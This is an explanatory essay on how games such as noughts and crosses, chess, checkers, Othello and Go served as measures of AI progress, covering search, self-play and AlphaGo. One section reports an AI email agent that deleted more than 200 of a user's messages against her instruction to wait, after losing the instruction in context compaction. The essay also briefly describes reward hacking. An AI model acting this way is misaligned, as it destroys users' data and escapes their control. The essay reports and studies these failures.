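# How games became the yardstick of AI progress, and what that did to AI safety research

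## What is a clean game setting, and why do researchers like it?

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tested their programs on games for about seventy years. They began with board games such as checkers and chess, then moved on to Go and Atari video games, and measured progress by wins, losses and points. Two younger fields, alignment and interpretability, later adopted many of the same games. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers and users actually want. Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from many numbers that are learned rather than chosen by a programmer.

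People in all these fields describe such games as "clean" settings. The word is informal and covers several properties that don't always occur together. Comparing noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) with managing someone's email helps to separate them. People now give the email task to AI agents, which are programs that take many steps on their own.

### A game as a decision process

Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, define a game as a formal system of rules with a measurable outcome, which an agent can affect by acting on full or partial knowledge of the state of play. The usual mathematical form for this is the Markov decision process. It has four parts, here filled in for a player of noughts and crosses who has the X's:

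- **States, S.** Every position the board can be in at X's turn or at the end. Nine squares, each blank, X or O, give at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements, and the rules exclude most of them.
- **Actions, A.** The empty squares, nine at most.
- **Transition rule, T(s, a, s′).** The probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. X moves again only after O has replied, so these probabilities describe how O tends to play.
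- **Reward, R(s, a).** The number the agent can expect to receive at once for taking action a in state s: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or for any move that does not end the game.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) stresses that the agent in this model may be quite unsure what its action will do, but always knows what state it is in, which is what "fully observed" means. The model also requires that the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Real board games can technically break this requirement. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) points out that the rules against repetition in chess and Go depend on earlier positions, so the current board position is not quite the whole state. Programmers deal with this by including the relevant history in the state.

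Once all four parts are in place, "playing well" has an exact meaning. The value of a state is the best total reward the agent can expect from there on:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over possible next states, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (in a short board game it is 1). A program can solve the equation by working backwards from finished games, whose results are known. Those results give the values of positions one move from the end, and so on back to the empty board. To avoid guessing at O's habits, the program can assume that O always picks the reply that is worst for X. Andrew Lea, writing for BCS, a British professional body for computing, notes that this kind of search can cover all of noughts and crosses. The game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

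In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent starts without knowing the transition rule or the reward, and learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In noughts and crosses, it could keep a table with an estimated chance of winning for each position, play thousands of games, and after each move shift the estimate for the old position a little towards the estimate for the new one. If the old position's estimate is 0.5, the new position's is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1, the old estimate rises to 0.54. Over many games, the final results gradually change the estimates for the opening positions too. For larger problems, a neural network replaces the table, because no computer could store an entry for every state.

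Game theorists use a related term, perfect information, for games such as noughts and crosses and chess, in which every player knows the position and all past moves. The term describes what all the players know, while "fully observed" describes what one agent can see of its environment, and the two occasionally differ. Rock-paper-scissors has no hidden board, yet Plaat's classification would make it a game of imperfect information, because the players choose at the same moment without knowing each other's choice. Neither term covers the opponent's intentions, but a noughts and crosses player doesn't need to know them, since searching the whole game is enough to avoid losing to anybody.

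### When the agent gets observations instead of states

The email assistant sees only messages, not the state it is acting on. It can't tell from them whether its user has already paid a bill by phone or is quietly trying to leave the job that fills half the inbox.

The partially observed Markov decision process adds two parts to the four above: a set of possible observations, Ω, and an observation function, O(s′, a, o), which gives the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The agent never receives the state. What it can do is keep a belief, b, which assigns a probability to each state, and revise that belief after every step:

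b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

To update its belief, the assistant predicts where the action probably led, then gives more weight to the states that make the new observation likely. The division only makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the assistant thinks a bill is equally likely to be paid or unpaid, and a reminder arrives. If suppliers send such reminders for 80% of unpaid bills and 20% of paid ones, the assistant's belief that the bill is unpaid should rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

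The assistant must now decide whether to pay. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that acting on the most probable state is not good enough in general, because an agent has to account for its own uncertainty and sometimes should gather more information first. For example, a robot lost in an office building may do better to look for a sign on the wall than to drive on. Similarly, the assistant can ask the user. Kaelbling and colleagues do not separate actions that change the world from actions that gather information in their model, because nearly every action does some of both. For instance, a query to the supplier may settle the question and also annoy the supplier.

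The formal model is still much tidier than email because it assumes a complete list of states and correct probabilities for moving between them. Nobody has such a list for a person's working life, so the assistant's designer can run the calculation above only on toy cases like the unpaid bill.

### Three kinds of cleanness

**The agent sees the whole state.** Schaul and colleagues observe that a purely reactive agent can play a game of perfect information, but when much of the state is hidden, the agent must remember and form hypotheses. A noughts-and-crosses program could lose all memory between moves and play just as well, because the board shows everything it needs to choose the next move.

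An email agent has no such protection. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through her inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and do nothing until she told it to. According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), the agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but then deleted more than 200 messages from her real one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records Yue's explanation that the agent lost her instruction during context compaction, when software condenses an agent's working text because it has grown too long. This is only one case, and the diagnosis is the user's own, but researchers have since recreated these conditions deliberately. In an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a language model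 works through a mailbox with a tool that returns up to 25 full messages at a time, so its working text fills quickly. No technical lock prevents the agent from deleting messages, so the only safeguard is the user's instruction to wait, which the agent has to retain.

Hidden state also makes failures harder to diagnose. A noughts-and-crosses program can see the whole board, so if it fails to win from a winning position, the fault lies in its reasoning or its aims. An assistant that sends a tactless reply may have had poor aims, or it may not have known that the recipient had just been bereaved.

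**The designer can write the goal down exactly as a score.** Noughts and crosses needs only three numbers, one each for a win, a draw and a loss. Schaul and colleagues list this ready-made reward among the main attractions of games, and they name language tasks among those that lack it. An email assistant, for example, is hard to score. Counting messages cleared per hour rewards deletion, and counting replies sent rewards needless replies. A user's rating at the end of the day is closer, but it reflects only what the user noticed. Without an exact score, the designer has to train the agent on a stand-in, and the agent may then do well on the stand-in but serve the user badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Two laboratories with different stand-ins also cannot tell whose assistant is better.

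**The researcher knows the ground truth and can check any claim against it.** Suppose an interpretability researcher suspects that a pattern inside a network records whether the centre square holds an X. She can set up every legal position and compare the pattern with the board. She can also label each of the network's moves as sound or a blunder, because the game has been searched completely. She would have more trouble checking whether a pattern inside the email assistant means "this message can wait", because whether a message can wait may depend on things that even its recipient hasn't decided. She could collect opinions, but she couldn't use them to tell a correct explanation from one that only sounds right.

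A setting can have some of these properties without the others. Covering the opponent's marks in noughts and crosses hides them from the player but doesn't change the score or what the researcher knows. Telling a program to play gracefully removes the score but leaves the whole board visible. Chess lacks only part of the ground truth. The researcher knows where every piece stands, but not whether perfect play ends in a win or a draw, which Lea lists as an open problem.

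| Setting | Agent sees the whole state | Goal is an exact score | Researcher can check claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | Yes | Yes | Yes, even the best move |
| The same, opponent's marks covered | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same, played "gracefully" | Yes | No | The position, but not the grace |
| Chess | Yes | Yes | The position, but often not the best move |
| A real inbox | No | No | Only in part |

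### Rules, restarts and the edge of the board

Other attractions of games are more practical, and they matter a great deal to anyone with a limited budget.

A clean game setting has fixed rules. A position in noughts and crosses means the same thing on every run, so researchers can repeat each other's experiments and expect the same result. Email conventions, by contrast, vary from office to office, and the software changes. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026), a project that trains agents to operate ordinary computer programs, rejected even public websites for training because redesigns and changing listings mean that no two runs would use the same site.

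In a clean game setting, the legal moves are few, and a program can list them. A researcher can then ask what else the player could have done at any point and how much better or worse each alternative was. By contrast, an email assistant with a single "send" command can write any text to any address, so the alternatives to a given reply are endless and a researcher can't look up the best one.

Researchers can restart a game as often as they like, and a loss has no lasting effects. Games are also fast, which matters because trial-and-error learning requires a great many plays. Schaul and colleagues put the speed of simple board games at millions of plays per second. An assistant that experiments on a live account, by contrast, leaves its errors in other people's inboxes, and the researcher cannot take back a message to see what a different one would have done.

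Finally, nothing a player does in noughts and crosses can alter the player, the rules or the scorekeeper. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and controller, and never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to influence. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a full model of it, and she is made of the same stuff, so events in it can change her. An email assistant is more like Emmy. Its instructions are text on a computer that it may be able to alter, the inbox may hold a message about replacing it, and some of its correspondents may be copies of the same model working for other people. Its off switch is also part of its world. Yue said she could not stop OpenClaw from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. No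 position in noughts and crosses represents someone trying to stop the game, so an experimenter studying how an agent responds to interruption has to add one.

### Rebuilding the inbox

Developers who want good email agents have made email more like a game. Microsoft Research explains that on a live system, every attempt writes to a real account, nobody can reset it between tries, and the true state is hidden. Its researchers therefore built twelve artificial "worlds", including a working imitation of a mail program, and kept control of the underlying databases. They describe this as trading "a little surface realism for a world we fully control". The agent still works through the screen and sees only part of what is going on, while the researchers can see everything. Each task comes with an answer drawn from the database. When a task calls for a change, the grader compares the database before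 and after, so an agent gets no credit for just saying it has done the job.

Training on all twelve worlds raised a fairly small model's success rate from 36.5% to 67.1%. But training a model on shallow copies of some sites made it worse, while training on detailed copies of the same sites improved it. The copy had to reproduce how actions in the real program affect one another, as well as give researchers control over the setting.

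Other groups have built similar mailboxes. *Agent-World* (2026) includes one with 2,000 invented messages and an automatic checker. *EmailBench* (2026) has 206 scenarios that run across mail, calendar, contacts and tasks. It checks both the final state of the records and the meaning of what the agent wrote, since an agent can issue valid commands and still pick the wrong record or stop halfway. All of these graders need somebody to decide first what the right outcome is. That is easy for "move Thursday's meeting to Friday and tell everyone invited". But a user who asks the assistant to keep the inbox under control has not said which messages matter, so a researcher has to decide that for them before a checker can grade the result.

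## How did checkers, chess and Othello become measures of machine intelligence?

A computer can search noughts and crosses to the end, so a program that never loses at it is not impressive. Chess is far too big to search this way. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible lines of play from the opening position. This was the first published article on programming a computer for chess. In it, Shannon argued for choosing the game and described a method of play that programmers were still refining half a century later.

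He did not think chess important in itself. He hoped it would serve as a "wedge" for similar but weightier problems, among them translating languages, routing telephone calls and making decisions in simplified military operations. He had four reasons for starting with chess:

- The rules define both the moves and the goal, checkmate, sharply.
- The problem is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult.
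- People generally believe that skilful play takes thought. A successful machine would force them either to admit that machines can think or to narrow what they mean by thinking.
- Chess has separate squares, pieces and turns, which suit a digital computer.

In a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), Shannon wrote that a match against a person would give a clear measure of the machine's ability.

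Most of Shannon's reasons for choosing chess are about convenience. Only the point about thinking connects chess with intelligence, and it depends on how people play. A machine might find the same moves by a process nobody would call thought, and Shannon's "either … or" allows for that.

### Looking ahead with a rough score

A program that can't reach the end of the game has to stop somewhere and estimate who is winning. Shannon proposed a formula for this, called an evaluation function. It gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has a rook where Black has a bishop (+2), one more doubled pawn than Black (−0.5) and ten more legal moves (+1), the position scores +2.5. Shannon admitted that the half and the tenth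 were only rough estimates.

White can't simply head for the position with the highest score, because Black also gets to choose. The minimax rule deals with this. It takes the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is to move, and carries the results back to the present position. In Shannon's illustration, White has three possible moves, Black has three replies to each, and White's moves turn out to be worth +1, −7 and −6. These nine invented scores give the same results:

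| White's move | Black's first reply | Second reply | Third reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +3 | +8 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

If White plays C in the hope of +9, Black will reply with the move that scores −6. Move A guarantees at least +1, so the program plays A.

Shannon called a program "Type A" if it examines every legal move in this way to a fixed depth. He expected it to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side means scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes even at a microsecond each. A fixed depth also gives misleading scores in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen has taken Black's, the program scores White as a queen ahead, although Black is about to recapture.

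His alternative, "Type B", would follow checks and captures until the position became quiet and ignore moves that looked pointless. Strong players do something similar. In an experiment by Adriaan de Groot, a chess master thinking aloud considered only 16 lines of play and 44 positions before choosing a move. Type B still uses minimax, and differs from Type A only in which lines it searches. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, programmers favoured Type B until the 1970s, and most programs today are closer to Type A with some selectivity added.

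### The alpha-beta cut

Type A did better than Shannon expected partly because of alpha-beta pruning, a shortcut from the late 1950s that skips positions that cannot affect the answer. In the table above, suppose the program has calculated that White can secure +1 with move A. It turns to B, and Black's first reply scores −7. B is now worth −7 at most, so the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, so C could still beat A. The second scores −6, so the program skips the third. It reaches the same decision after scoring six positions instead of nine.

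The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it takes B first, then C, then A, it has to score all nine positions, because it reaches the bad moves before it has found a good one. Plaat (1996) gives the general result in *Research & Re-Search*. With w legal moves in every position and a search d half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn), plain minimax scores w^d positions. With perfect ordering and an even d, alpha-beta needs to score only 2w^(d/2) − 1. For the table, that means five positions instead of nine. For chess, with about 35 legal moves and a depth of six half-moves, it means about 86,000 instead of 1.8 billion. The best order isn't known in advance, but programmers found good ways to guess it.

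Several people seem to have had the idea independently. Plaat reports that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon were the first to publish a form of it, that John McCarthy may have thought of it earlier, and that Arthur Samuel said his checkers program already included it, but that he had considered other parts more important.

### Samuel's checkers player

Shannon thought the chief weakness of his machine was that it could not learn from its mistakes, and he suggested a second program that would adjust the evaluation function in light of results. Arthur Samuel, whose main interest was learning, tried something close to this at IBM and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He chose a game because it removes many of the complications of real life, and checkers because its simple rules let him concentrate on learning. He also wanted rules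 that were definite and known in advance, which he noted many economically important problems lack. He thought matches against people would also convince those who did not believe that machines could learn.

Samuel's program used minimax and a weighted sum of features, much as Shannon had proposed, and he tried two ways of improving it. One was to store positions with the scores the program had calculated for them by searching ahead. If the program searched three half-moves ahead and reached a stored position whose score came from an earlier search of three half-moves, it in effect searched six half-moves ahead.

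The other way was to adjust the weights through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against copies of itself. Samuel called his two copies Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. Alpha compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking ahead from a later one, and changed its weights to bring the two closer. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost a few games, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to move it away from the poor weights it had settled on.

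In the first test series, of 28 games, Alpha played extremely badly at first, but by the end people described it as "a better-than-average player". Its progress was erratic, and it still couldn't win a standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel also measured progress by comparing the program's ranking of legal moves with the moves that masters had played. If L is the number of legal moves that the program ranked below the master's choice and H the number it ranked above, the measure is (L − H) ÷ (L + H). With eight moves below and two above, that gives 0.6, roughly what Samuel's best hand-picked formula achieved.

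The program did not learn what to aim for. Samuel programmed it to count having more pieces than its opponent as good. He explained that if he had counted it as bad instead, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose.

Samuel refused to give the program standard openings or other human knowledge of the game because, unlike the builders of tournament programs, he was studying learning and did not want to win by other means. His later report, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a much stronger program with full alpha-beta pruning, but it still could not outplay checkers masters.

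### Why chess, when other games would have done?

Shannon's formal reasons don't explain why chess became the standard, since checkers, Go and the matchstick game Nim also have exact rules and a clear winner. In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a social history of chess programs, Ensmenger (2011) looks for the explanation in the culture around the game.

Chess had prestige among Western intellectuals, who had long treated it as a summit of human thought. Simon and William Chase wrote in 1973 that a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess was also familiar to people in computing, while few people outside Asia knew Go. Shannon and Alan Turing both played chess, and employers in the early computer industry looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

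Chess players had also spent a century writing their games down. A move written as Be5 (bishop to the square e5) needs little conversion to become computer data, so programmers already had openings, endings, puzzles and master games on which to test every change to their programs. Correspondence chess had accustomed players to opponents they never saw, which made a computer opponent less strange.

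Then there were the ratings. The US Chess Federation had adopted the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, by the 1960s. It turns the difference between two players' ratings into an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0:

E = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Here D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player rated 200 points below the opponent has an expected score of about 0.24. After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K sets how fast ratings change. If K is 20, this player gains about 15 points by winning and drops about 5 by losing. A computer could be rated in the same system as human players, and its programmers could report progress as a single number on a scale that people already trusted. The number depends only on results, so it carries no information about how a player chooses moves, which many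 AI researchers had hoped to learn.

Tournaments provided results, rules for settling disputes, and an audience. In 1967 MacHack, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the first program to beat a person in official tournament play. AI researchers also arranged a game between MacHack and Hubert Dreyfus, to answer the philosopher's broad attack on AI, in which he had mocked the chess programs of the day. MacHack won, and they publicised the result widely. Ensmenger notes that Dreyfus had never claimed to play well and that his loss had no bearing on his argument.

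The last advantage was that search improved with every faster computer. Ensmenger calls the relation linear, which slightly overstates the gain, because even with ideal pruning each extra half-move in chess multiplies the work by about six, the square root of 35. But a programmer with a machine six times as fast could search a half-move deeper without a new idea. In the 1970s, a critical British review, the Lighthill Report, led to cuts in AI funding. Chess researchers could still show steady gains during that period, while researchers working on language or automated deduction had nothing comparable.

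### Racing fruit flies

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who resigned the last game after 19 moves. Deep Blue had 480 custom-built chess chips and examined about 200 million positions a second. Simon and Newell had predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be world champion within ten years, so they were off by about thirty years. According to an essay by the Computer History Museum, Deep Blue used mostly the same software techniques as programs from twenty years earlier and won mainly because its hardware was faster.

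People reacted much as Shannon had foreseen, and many narrowed the meaning of "thinking". In a 1996 remark quoted by Ensmenger, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said he had once believed that chess required thought but now saw that a player could bypass it, as an aircraft flies without flapping its wings. Deep Blue's builders did not call it intelligent either, and said that if the building caught fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run out while the machine would stay where it was.

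McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was harsher. He had helped to spread the saying that chess is the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists used to work out much of their science. *Chess as the Drosophila of AI* (McCarthy, 1990) credits the phrase to Alexander Kronrod, a Soviet mathematician who may have needed it to placate physicists annoyed at how much computer time he spent on a chess match. In *Science* in 1997, McCarthy turned the comparison against computer chess, asking readers to imagine that geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing: "We would have some science, but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies."

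Ensmenger develops the complaint into a historical thesis by comparing chess to the fruit fly. Robert Kohler's history of fruit-fly genetics shows that the choice of a laboratory animal always influences which research gets done. The fly suited university laboratories, but it suited some questions better than others, so research on how parents pass on their genes flourished while embryology was neglected. Geneticists also changed the fly by breeding a standard version that fitted their maps. Ensmenger argues that chess had a similar effect on AI. Deep search won tournaments, so it drew effort away from other methods and problems, and programmers turned chess into a game of fast calculation that had little in common with the game people play. One important difference, in his view, is that fly research produced a great deal of fundamental theory and computer chess produced very little.

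### Did chess narrow AI?

The evidence for narrowing is good within computer chess. After Chess 4.0 won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s with deep search and alpha-beta, programmers almost completely abandoned Type B, and for a sound reason. As the Computer History Museum explains, any rule of thumb for discarding bad-looking moves will sometimes discard a brilliant one, and an opponent that searches everything will find it. So the tournaments correctly showed which program was better at winning.

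Whether that counts as a wrong turn depends on what the programmers wanted. Newell, Shaw and Simon valued chess programs as simulations of human thinking, and by that standard brute-force search was a dead end. Ensmenger groups Shannon with them because he preferred Type B. But Shannon also wrote that the strategy should suit the computer's strengths and that a computer should rely on brute calculation more than people do, so he would have had less reason to be disappointed.

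The evidence that chess narrowed AI as a whole is much weaker. The Computer History Museum describes deep search as already in decline in the wider field by the 1980s. Many researchers had moved to expert systems, which apply large collections of if-then rules taken from human specialists, and companies were selling them. Chess programmers instead turned to special hardware, and by 1997 their work was largely irrelevant to the rest of AI. This is difficult to reconcile with the idea that chess was holding the field back at the time. Ensmenger's thesis is more plausible for the 1970s, its main focus, but he relies mostly on tournament history and the testimony of people involved. Counting papers, grants or posts in different areas would better test whether chess displaced other work.

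Chess may only have reflected a preference for search that researchers already had. Newell and Simon believed that search guided by rules of thumb could solve AI problems in general. They built the Logic Theorist, which proved theorems, and the General Problem Solver on that principle, and chess appealed to them as a good example of it. They would probably have worked on search even without chess. This evidence suggests that competition narrowed computer chess, while the wider enthusiasm for search had other origins and chess made it more visible.

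Researchers also carried several techniques over from games to other search problems, according to Plaat, so the charge that chess produced little theory needs some qualification. One is iterative deepening, in which a program searches one level deep, then two, then three, and uses each result to order the next search. Another is the transposition table, which stores positions so that the program doesn't have to analyse them again when it reaches them by a different route. But Plaat found that such ideas spread slowly, partly for non-scientific reasons, and thought there should have been more examples. Some search methods came from outside games. A*, used in much route-finding software, came from work on a robot called Shakey.

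Plaat's own research shows another use for real games. For years, theorists had studied an alternative to alpha-beta called SSS*, which always expands the most promising part of the tree first. Proofs and simulations on artificial trees suggested that it would examine fewer positions but need too much memory. Plaat tested it in three tournament-quality programs, for chess, checkers and Othello, and found that it needed no more memory than alpha-beta and was not significantly more efficient. The artificial trees lacked features of real ones, such as the way a position's score tends to resemble the scores of the positions that follow it. So a model system that is too simple can mislead researchers, and in this case testing on full-sized games corrected the error.

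Chess also taught psychologists that human players rarely look more than a move or two ahead and rely heavily on recognising patterns. Ensmenger accepts this, and blames the way minimax came to define the game rather than chess itself. The history of the fruit fly supports a similar distinction between a model system and how researchers use it. Ensmenger points out that biologists later brought wild flies into the laboratory to study populations. The fly also returned to embryology, and in 1995 three biologists shared a Nobel Prize for discovering how genes control the early development of its embryos. A model system can therefore help answer a question that researchers using it had neglected for decades, if they change what they do with it.

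### After the machines won

Plaat wrote in 1996 that a program, Chinook, was world checkers champion and that most observers thought Othello programs were better than the best human players, while the top humans were still ahead in chess. Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta had built Chinook, which won its title in 1994 when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. In 2007 the group proved that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

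In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap in a line. Paul Rosenbloom's IAGO played at championship level by the early 1980s. Later in the decade, Kai-Fu Lee and Sanjoy Mahajan wrote BILL, which used statistics from past games to decide how much each feature of a position should count. In 1997, a few months after Deep Blue's victory, Michael Buro's Logistello beat the world champion, Takeshi Murakami, in all six games of their match. Such programs use methods that Samuel refused to use. *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes how they take their opening moves from huge databases, examine hundreds of millions of positions per move in mid-game, and play the last 20 to 30 moves perfectly by searching to the end of the game.

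Working alone, Takizawa (2023) proved in *Othello is Solved* that perfect play leads to a draw, as expert players had expected. He listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise with 50 squares still empty, treating mirror images as the same, and picked out 2,587 whose results would together settle the game. To confirm those results, he solved about 1.5 billion later positions with a modified version of an existing alpha-beta program. The whole search covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, out of an estimated 10²⁸ possible. Takizawa calls this a weak solution, meaning that his program never loses from the opening position but may fail to punish an opponent's blunder.

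Takizawa calls the result a "monumental achievement for humanity", but he had no academic funding and did most of the computing under a rule at his employer, Preferred Networks, that lets staff spend a fifth of their working time on their own projects. IBM had shown even less attachment to Deep Blue, which it took apart straight after the match. Ensmenger sums up the history by saying that computers got much better at chess while fewer and fewer people cared.

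Chess and Othello stopped being useful measures of progress once every good program could beat every person, because a match against a person no longer separated one program from another. Researchers did return to both games for other purposes. AlphaZero learned chess entirely by self-play, and interpretability researchers trained a language model on Othello moves to find out what it represented internally. To measure progress, though, researchers needed a game that people still won. Many had already settled on Go, which has so many possible moves that even alpha-beta could not search deep enough to help much. When Ensmenger published his history in 2011, the best Go programs still played like advanced amateurs.

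## What did Go change about how AI programs were built and judged?

Like chess, Go is a two-player game in which both players see the whole board and the rules determine who has won. Players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, capture stones by surrounding them, and try to control more of the board than the opponent. Minimax search had produced top-level programs in chess, checkers and Othello, but Go programs that used it were far weaker than the best human players.

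Go was harder for programs than chess partly because it has more possible moves. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 per position, against 35 in chess. To look six half-moves ahead with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta search has to score about 86,000 positions in chess and 31 million in Go. Deep Blue could have scored 31 million chess positions in under a second, so the number of moves alone would not have ruled out a decent Go program.

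Scoring the positions was a worse problem. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces to estimate roughly who is ahead. All Go stones are worth the same, and whether a group of them survives may depend on fighting many moves later. Nobody could write a good formula for this. Without one, a program also has no good way to choose which moves to examine first, and with no pruning at all, the 31 million positions become about 240 trillion.

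Some critics of computer chess liked Go because, if calculation could not win the game, researchers would have to find more general methods. *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (Levinson, Hsu and colleagues, 1991) sets out the views of a conference panel. Jonathan Schaeffer, who later won the checkers title with Chinook, complained that most work on chess programs was "engineering, not science", because programmers gained more from a slightly faster program than from long-term research on learning. David Wilkins of SRI International thought that faster hardware had made chess less useful for research and that Go was a better domain.

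### Finishing the game instead of judging it

The first big advance, in 2006, was Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program finishes the game many times with quick, partly random moves and counts the wins. If it wins 60 of 100 such playouts, the position scores 0.6. The rules determine who won each finished game, so nobody has to write a formula for scoring unfinished ones. The program then runs more playouts on moves that have done well so far.

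Plaat recalls how strange the new method seemed to programmers used to minimax, because they had learned to check every move and it deliberately skipped some. It still played Go much better than minimax did, though it did not get past the level of strong amateurs.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, combined this search with neural networks in a program called AlphaGo. Silver's team trained the networks in stages:

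1. A policy network learned to predict the moves of strong human players from 30 million positions played on an online Go server. Given a board, it assigns a probability to every legal move. Its favourite was the human's actual move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier system.
2. A copy of this network improved through self-play against earlier versions of itself. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. The copy came to beat the original in more than 80% of games.
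3. A value network learned to predict the winner from the board alone, which gave the team the evaluation function that nobody could write by hand. When they trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results. They fixed this by generating 30 million new games by self-play and taking one position from each.

During play, the search grows a tree of possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. AlphaGo scored that position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick playout, and used the score to update the estimated value of every move on the path.

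Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give the full rule for choosing which move to follow. At each position, the program takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits to all moves) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average score of the simulations that went through the move so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets how adventurous the search is. Here is one step with invented numbers, 100 earlier visits and c set to 1:

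| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | +0.30 | 0.07 | 0.37 |
| B | 0.3 | 19 | +0.20 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0.50 | **0.40** |

The program follows C because it has tried C only once, even though C has the worst average. If the new position scores −0.6, C's average drops to −0.35 and its total to just below zero, so the next simulation goes to A. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits, which here is A.

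AlphaGo's search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the one improved by self-play, even though the self-play network was stronger. Silver's team suspected this was because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one.

### The match in Seoul

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and in October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, and won 4–1. Plaat reports that specialists had expected even grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away.

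Forecasts about games had been wrong before, some too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Simon and Newell had expected a computer chess champion about thirty years too soon. Schaeffer told the 1991 panel that conventional methods would not beat the world chess champion "for a long time to come", and Deep Blue did it six years later. The Go forecasters seem to have relied on the recent rate of progress, which was a poor guide once a new method arrived.

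The match also changed how people talked about machine play. In the second game, commentators first took AlphaGo's Move 37 for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Observers had dismissed Deep Blue as a calculator, but some commentators called AlphaGo's surprising moves beautiful and creative, and professionals began to study them. The result showed how strong AlphaGo was against a great human player, but not that it was hard to fool. Researchers later trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting their blind spots.

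### Learning from nobody

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, used no human games. It had a single network, which took a position and gave both move probabilities, p, and a predicted result, v. The network began with random weights and improved by repeating a cycle:

1. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move.
2. For every position, it stores the share of visits each move received in the search, π, and the eventual result for the player to move, z, which is +1 or −1.
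3. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
4. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the current best, it takes over the self-play.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose the network predicts v = 0.3 and the player goes on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Suppose also that the search stopped at the visit counts in the table above, so π is 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, while p is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The second term is then 0.66, and it would fall to its minimum of 0.54 if p matched π. The last term penalises large weights, θ, to discourage memorising (c here is not the constant used in the search).

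The cycle works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. This gives the network a slightly better player to imitate, and each improvement strengthens the next search. Samuel's checkers program had used a simple version of this idea, correcting its scores by looking ahead. Some alignment researchers later modelled proposals on AlphaGo Zero's version.

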